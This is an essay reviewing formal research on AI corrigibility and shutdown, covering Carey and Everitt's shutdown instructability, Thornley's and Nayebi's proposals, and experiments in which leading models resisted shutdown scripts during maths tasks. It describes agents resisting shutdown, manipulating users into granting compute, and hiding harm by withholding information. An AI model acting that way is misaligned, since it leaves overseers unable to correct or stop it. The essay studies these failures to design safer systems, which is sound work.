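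Several years before *Human Control*, Carey (2017) examined a more worrying failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, giving scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose a programming mistake makes the chatbot certain that every user likes talking to it. A request to stop would not change this belief, so the chatbot would carry on, ignoring the correction that the mistake made necessary. Carey argued that researchers should look for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that an entire prior or reward function is correct.

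*Human Control* adds an example in which the agent can shut down, do task A or do task B, and the user is equally likely to prefer each. The right task is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and shutdown 0. The agent can gain a small bonus by manipulating the user, but this shifts the user's answer one or two places along the list. A CIRL agent that is fairly confident about the size of the shift takes the bonus and infers the user's preference by reversing the shift it expects. The user gets more than 2/3 if the agent is right about the size, but an average of about −2/3 if it is wrong, because it then never picks what the user wanted. (The bonus in the printed formula is too large to give this result.) An agent that follows the user's answer without manipulating it gets 2/3 either way.

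Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, *constrained optimisation*, has the agent maximise any reward, choosing only among policies that meet all three conditions. If at least one such policy exists, the algorithm's output is shutdown instructable. The proof is immediate because the algorithm uses the definition as its constraints, and all the difficulty lies in supplying those constraints to a real agent.

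### What the definition permits

Shutdown instructability covers most of the original four-part definition. An obedient agent assists with shutdown, preserves the link between a shutdown request and the shutdown itself, and can't leave subagents running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls shutdown instructability a stronger and more nuanced definition of not resisting shutdown than its own, which allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later.

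Shutdown instructability matches the original definition of corrigibility least well on manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more compute. Suppose the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 10 units of harm. Running the agent is then worth 90, so a vigilant human leaves it on. If the agent would also obey a shutdown request, and shutting it down would do no harm, it is shutdown instructable, but its manipulation violates the second part of the original definition.

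The guarantee of benefit still holds, since people are better off with the agent than without it. If the extra compute later led to a disaster, *U* would include that loss, and a human who could foresee it would have to request shutdown. But most people would hesitate to say they control an agent that talks them into giving it resources. Carey and Everitt seem to have defined control over one decision, whether the agent keeps running, so control over what it does while running needs another definition.

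A less dramatic case shows that the definition can even let a system avoid shutdown by withholding information. Suppose that a chatbot helps three out of four users, for a utility of 1 each, and harms the fourth, for −1. The chatbot knows who the fourth user is, but the users don't. If it keeps quiet, each user expects a utility of 1/2 from continuing, so all of them can leave it on and still count as vigilant. If it told them, the fourth would shut it down and the average utility would rise to 3/4. Under Carey and Everitt's formula, this is possible because vigilance depends only on what the human knows, although they say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information.

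They also allow an agent to manipulate someone *into* vigilance, as long as it does enough good to make up for the manipulation. Letting agents prompt their own shutdown has some merit. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier rule against causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent may rightly encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. But an honest warning would usually be enough in such cases.

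Some of this leniency comes from defining the property by behaviour and consequences. The original definition forbids *attempts* to manipulate, so formalising it directly would probably require a definition of intent. Carey and Everitt argue that a behavioural definition is easier to test because it needs no access to the agent's internals and no assumption that the agent maximises utility. This is true of obedience, which a tester can check by issuing requests, but it is less convincing for vigilance and caution, since a tester would have to know what is good for the human.

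### The circularity objection

The same dependence on human values is also a problem for the algorithm. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, so an agent that used constrained optimisation directly would need to know that function. But designers who could write it down could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people when the agent's utility function is wrong. Carey and Everitt raise this objection and accept that an algorithm that takes the true utility function as an input is unsatisfactory.

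Carey and Everitt reply that the definition sets a target for methods that don't need full knowledge of human values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, an agent could explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. To support caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Researchers can use the definition to say what these methods must achieve together. Carey and Everitt expect some of the methods to fall short, and leave future work to determine when they come close enough.

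This is a good defence of the definition. A target can refer to something nobody can measure exactly. Doctors, for example, can define a safe drug by its effects on every future patient and then estimate those effects from a trial. The target also doesn't require complete knowledge of what people value. Vigilance depends on whether running the agent is better than shutting it down, and a person can often judge that without being able to rank every possible plan. Obedience doesn't refer to human values at all, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has outsourced its work to other agents.

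The reply is a weaker defense of the algorithm. If designers put an estimate of human utility into the constraints, an agent could formally satisfy them even if its users were not vigilant at all. This resembles the weakness Carey found in CIRL in 2017, where safety depended on getting a large and complicated model right. Of the three conditions, obedience looks the most suitable for the small, verified module he hoped for, but an agent that was only obedient could still persuade its users never to ask it to stop.

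The theorem covers only perfect vigilance, but its proof extends easily to imperfect vigilance. Suppose that the agent is obedient and cautious, that the human fails to request a needed shutdown with probability 1%, and that such a failure lowers utility by at most 50 compared with shutting down. Expected utility then can't fall below −0.5. For a chatbot, designers might be able to estimate both numbers and accept the result. For the systems that worry Carey most, one missed request could do so much harm that even a very small probability of missing it would leave the guarantee with little value.

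## Do the definitions describe real AI systems?

All of these results are about models, and it is not obvious how far they apply to the systems that companies build. In *AMA*, a two-day question session on the Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano (2021) thought it a good idea to apply this kind of analysis to the reinforcement learning systems that people deploy, and valuable to get researchers thinking about those systems formally. He also had three concerns, though he warned that his thoughts were half-baked.

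He expected most useful systems to have problematic control incentives, so a test for them could not work as a filter. The program that orders maths exercises, for example, has a control incentive on students' beliefs but is harmless. To tell harmful systems from harmless ones, developers would need to know in much more detail how a particular agent responds to its incentives, and with that knowledge they might not need a general framework. He also thought that the formalism missed important incentives. Suppose that agent A predicts the world, and agent B picks whichever action gets the best prediction from A. B's utility comes from a prediction that A makes before the action has changed anything, so on the natural diagram the future world is not on the path from B's decision to its utility. B therefore has no control incentive on the future world, even though the two agents together steer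 it.

Carey replied that he basically agreed with Christiano on the facts but read them more favourably. He accepted that nobody could remove every control incentive, and proposed a "more modest goal". For particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, researchers would prove either how to remove an agent's incentives to influence those variables or why this is impossible under realistic assumptions. An impossibility proof could justify putting resources into approaches that rely more on learning. Carey conceded that his group had not engaged much with safety in the preceding year, partly because the projects had to fit into people's PhDs. Everitt replied separately to the two-agent example, and was confident that diagrams with several agents would cover it.

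The later work got about halfway to Carey's goal. Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to control human values, but preferences in the simulated recommender still drifted. Causal indifference removes the agent's reason to influence shutdown requests, but the agent may still suppress them as a side effect of something else. Carey had also wanted to deal with side effects. By 2024 he had defined them as impact incentives, which partly answers Christiano's third concern but doesn't remove any side effects.

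Other researchers have since proved the kind of results Carey wanted. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi shows that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero, reach catastrophic states that still give a small reward, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximizes its total reward therefore has an incentive to keep running and rewire itself.

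*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without sacrificing performance. The method elicits predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty, and uses them to set the reward when updates go ahead. Performance matters because *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that technical solutions to shutdown carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and Carey concedes that a system redesigned to have safer incentives may perform worse than the original. Nayebi's proof uses a standard model of sequential decisions rather than a causal diagram, which lends some support to Christiano's doubt about whether researchers need this particular framework.

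### What designers can know and measure

In his thesis, Carey asks why only a handful of researchers have used incentive concepts in experiments, and suggests that designers often don't know enough to apply them. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, they need either the agent's own causal model of how posts change preferences, or data on how preferences would develop naturally. Most leading systems don't use causal models, and data about users can be expensive.

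Jonathan Richens and Everitt published a theorem in 2024 that offers a partial solution. They proved that an agent can achieve its goals robustly across a wide enough range of changes to its environment only if it has learned the environment's causal structure. In the sprinkler example, an agent that keeps choosing well after someone lays new turf, changes the soil or cuts off the water must in effect know which of these things affects which. If capable agents already contain causal models, designers might be able to use those models to shape the agents' incentives.

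Carey cautions that real systems are not fully general, and an agent need not have a complete causal model if it can't respond appropriately to every change. Even when an agent has one, its designers may not be able to extract it, because the agent may store it across thousands or millions of weights. He suggests testing whether leading systems contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with networks that play chess and Othello, and looking for ways to extract them.

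Even a correct diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, although it can rule one out. Ben's recommender gained ten percentage points in clicks from shifting his opinions, and the diagram would look the same if it had gained a hundredth of a point. Carey ran into this limit when he worked on shutdown. The chatbot that obeys its users and the chatbot that does the opposite have the same arrows, since the request influences the decision in both cases. This limit is close to Christiano's second concern, and three years later Carey listed it as a limitation of his own work.

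Measuring the strength of an incentive is also difficult. To find out how much a recommender gains by changing Cal's opinions, researchers must know how often he would click on political posts if his opinions had stayed as they would have been with other posts. No experiment can show this directly, because Cal would have to both see political posts and not see them. Carey points out that response, control and impact incentives all involve comparisons of this kind. Researchers don't need to estimate them when a graph alone rules the incentive out, but they do when they want to measure its strength. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not help, because it implies only that agents can predict the effects of interventions. Carey concludes that researchers will have to assume that certain variables are independent, or find alternative definitions that are easier to test.

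Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can learn about an agent without looking inside it. They assume that the agent is competent in the environments where it was observed, and that it acts on a causal model of the world that the observer can't see. From the data, they calculate upper and lower bounds on how much better one action would look to the agent than another in a new environment.

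Suppose an auditor has records of a recommender in one country and wants to predict what it will do in another. If the calculation shows that the recommender would value political posts above other posts by between 0.1 and 0.4, the auditor can be sure it won't choose the other posts. If the range runs from −0.2 to 0.3, the auditor can't tell from the records which it will choose. The bounds are tight, so no analysis of the same data can narrow them without further assumptions. Knowing the causal diagram can narrow them, while allowing for a less competent or less rational agent widens them.

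Bellot and colleagues can bound an agent's beliefs about harm and fairness in the same way. This supports Carey's general approach, since it shows that causal assumptions add information that behaviour alone can't supply. But an auditor who has only the records may often end up with a range that includes zero.

### What counts as an agent

Carey's models start with a decision node, so somebody has already decided what the agent is. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Everitt and others, tries to provide a test for this. It treats a system as an agent if the system would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a gardener is an agent and a sprinkler timer is not, because if water began to kill the grass, a gardener who knew this would leave the sprinkler off, while the timer would keep watering.

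In a comment on LessWrong, Ryan Carey agreed that the test works in diagrams that already separate ordinary variables from the mechanisms behind them. A researcher only has to check for a path from the mechanism that sets the utility to the one that sets the policy. But these parts aren't labelled in a physical system, so someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes it counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle must be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition adds some conceptual clarity, but mainly by showing how hard it is to identify agents.

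This is a bigger problem for some of his definitions than for others. A control incentive requires a utility, and the Q-learning example showed that people can reasonably disagree about which quantity in a system is the utility. Obedience is much easier to apply, since a tester can check it by issuing requests. Subagents are harder to identify. If an assistant has started a dozen programs to handle parts of a task, someone has to decide which are subagents and which are ordinary software that can safely keep running.

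### Whether the formulas match the words

A formal property can also be clear and still differ from what people meant. Alexander Turner, whose idea of non-obstruction Carey and Everitt formalised, criticised another researcher for calling an agent corrigible when the proof covered only a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. The researcher replied that mathematicians normally reuse everyday words in this way. In his own work, Turner writes his formal measure of power as POWER and argues separately that it is a reasonable proxy for ordinary power. Carey and Everitt avoid most of the confusion by giving their property its own name, shutdown instructability.

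Turner also asked how an agent could distinguish a human pressing the button from a rock falling on it. In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent can't confuse the two, because *H* is defined as the human's request. A real system receives only a signal, and its designers have to make sure that the signal matches the request.

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted an AI that makes people more powerful, in the sense that their actions get them what they value, but his formula failed badly to capture this. The formula considers a person whose action may not fit their real values. The AI's score is how good the outcome is by the values the action expresses, minus how good the outcome would have been, by those same values, if the action had fitted the person's real ones.

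One example of the problem is a restaurant where half the diners love pizza and half love cake. Each diner values their favourite at 1, the other dish at 0 and a wrecked kitchen at −10. The waiter knows which dish each diner prefers.

| What the waiter does | Credit | Subtracted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves what the diner orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serves mistaken orders, but wrecks the kitchen when diners order what they really want | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

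The destructive waiter wins easily because subtracting a terrible outcome raises the score. Since diners nearly always order what they want, the kitchen would be destroyed almost every evening. Harms had intended the subtracted term only as a baseline. He later withdrew the formula and recommended keeping it as a cautionary tale, noting that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have spotted the problem.

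The episode partly supports Carey, since a vaguer proposal would have been harder to refute. But it also shows that writing an idea down precisely doesn't make it right, or even make the mistake easy to spot. Carey and Everitt have better protection against this kind of error because they prove that the human benefits when their conditions hold. Harms still wants more theory, arguing that engineers can't safely learn what is wrong with a very powerful AI by deploying it, so they need a theory of how minds work to know what to check beforehand.

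Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from the agent's preferences instead of the human's interests. His version of the problem is to create an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He had earlier proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. Suppose running on is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent's expected value is 6 if it leaves the button alone. If the agent can reduce the chance of a press to 10%, its expected value rises to 9.2, so it will interfere.

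One of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions how much follows from such preferences. It gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone has asked.

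Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. He proves that, under some other conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If blocking the shutdown button changes only how long the agent will probably run, the agent gains nothing by blocking it, and does worse if blocking takes any effort. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the proposal in training reinforcement learning agents and language models.

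Unlike Carey and Everitt's definition, Thornley's doesn't refer to the human's utility, so it escapes the circularity objection, but it also doesn't ensure that the human knows when to press the button. Thornley's definition requires the agent to be competent, whereas a useless agent that always shuts down can meet all of Carey and Everitt's conditions. It also forbids agents from causing their own shutdown, which Carey and Everitt allow.

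Nayebi tries to keep the guarantee of benefit without giving the agent a full account of human values. He criticises Carey and Everitt for assuming access to an explicit baseline of human utility, which he thinks makes their framework hard to deploy. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has five separate goals in order of priority:

1. defer to the human
2. keep the off switch working
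3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that close off future options
5. do the task

Each goal has a weight large enough that the goals ranked below it cannot outweigh it. With weights of 15, 7, 6, 5 and 1, for example, and a task worth between −1 and 1, deferring to the human instead of acting alone is worth 30 points. The other four goals together can change the total by at most 26 points, so the agent always defers. If the system learns its goals imperfectly, the probability of a violation stays below a constant times the size of the error. This bound is more realistic than Carey and Everitt's conditions, which must hold with probability 1.

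Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do harm, so to guarantee benefit he adds vigilance and caution, then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. Carey had hoped that other researchers would use shutdown instructability as a reference point for new proposals, as Nayebi does here.

The definitions still depend on human values, through their assumptions about the overseer and the environment. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, while Nayebi assumes that the human already is. The truthfulness goal helps less than it might seem to, because it penalises only false statements and would not penalise the chatbot for staying silent about which user it is harming.

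### Rules in plain language

Developers today usually tell a model how to behave well in ordinary language, either in a prompt or in written principles that guide its training, as in Constitutional AI. Nayebi objects that such methods merge all the rules into a single learned score, so nothing guarantees that obedience will take priority over the task when the two conflict.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested how well plain instructions get models to accept shutdown, in experiments that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes as the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the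 time.

Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over any other. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. Giving the models the reason for the shutdown also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

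These results count against the idea that only a formal method can make a model accept shutdown, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds little evidence in them of a catastrophic danger. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model, and allowing the shutdown would not have prevented any serious harm. However, the researchers found wording that worked by trial and error, and success on a list of maths problems is weak evidence of how a system would behave when more is at stake.

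A definition of obedience describes what the researchers were measuring, though it would not have told them what to write in the prompt. They imposed a shutdown request and counted how often the model stopped, which estimates P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)). By Carey and Everitt's standard, even 2% resistance is a failure. The experiments did not test vigilance, since the models had no human to inform or mislead.

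### Starting from the problem

Carey responds to the limits of his work by advising researchers to work backwards from a safety problem, as he did with shutdown, and to use incentives and diagrams where they help. Some of his earlier work instead developed the concepts first and then looked for applications.

Carey thinks some problems need their own theories. One is vigilance, in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything the overseer needs to know. Another is how to get systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could provide a first analysis of explanation by identifying which observations, or which weights inside the system, would change an optimal agent's decision if someone altered them. A fuller analysis would have to measure how much each one affects the decision. Researchers would also need to find out whether the system can explain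 itself at all, which Carey notes has little to do with incentives.
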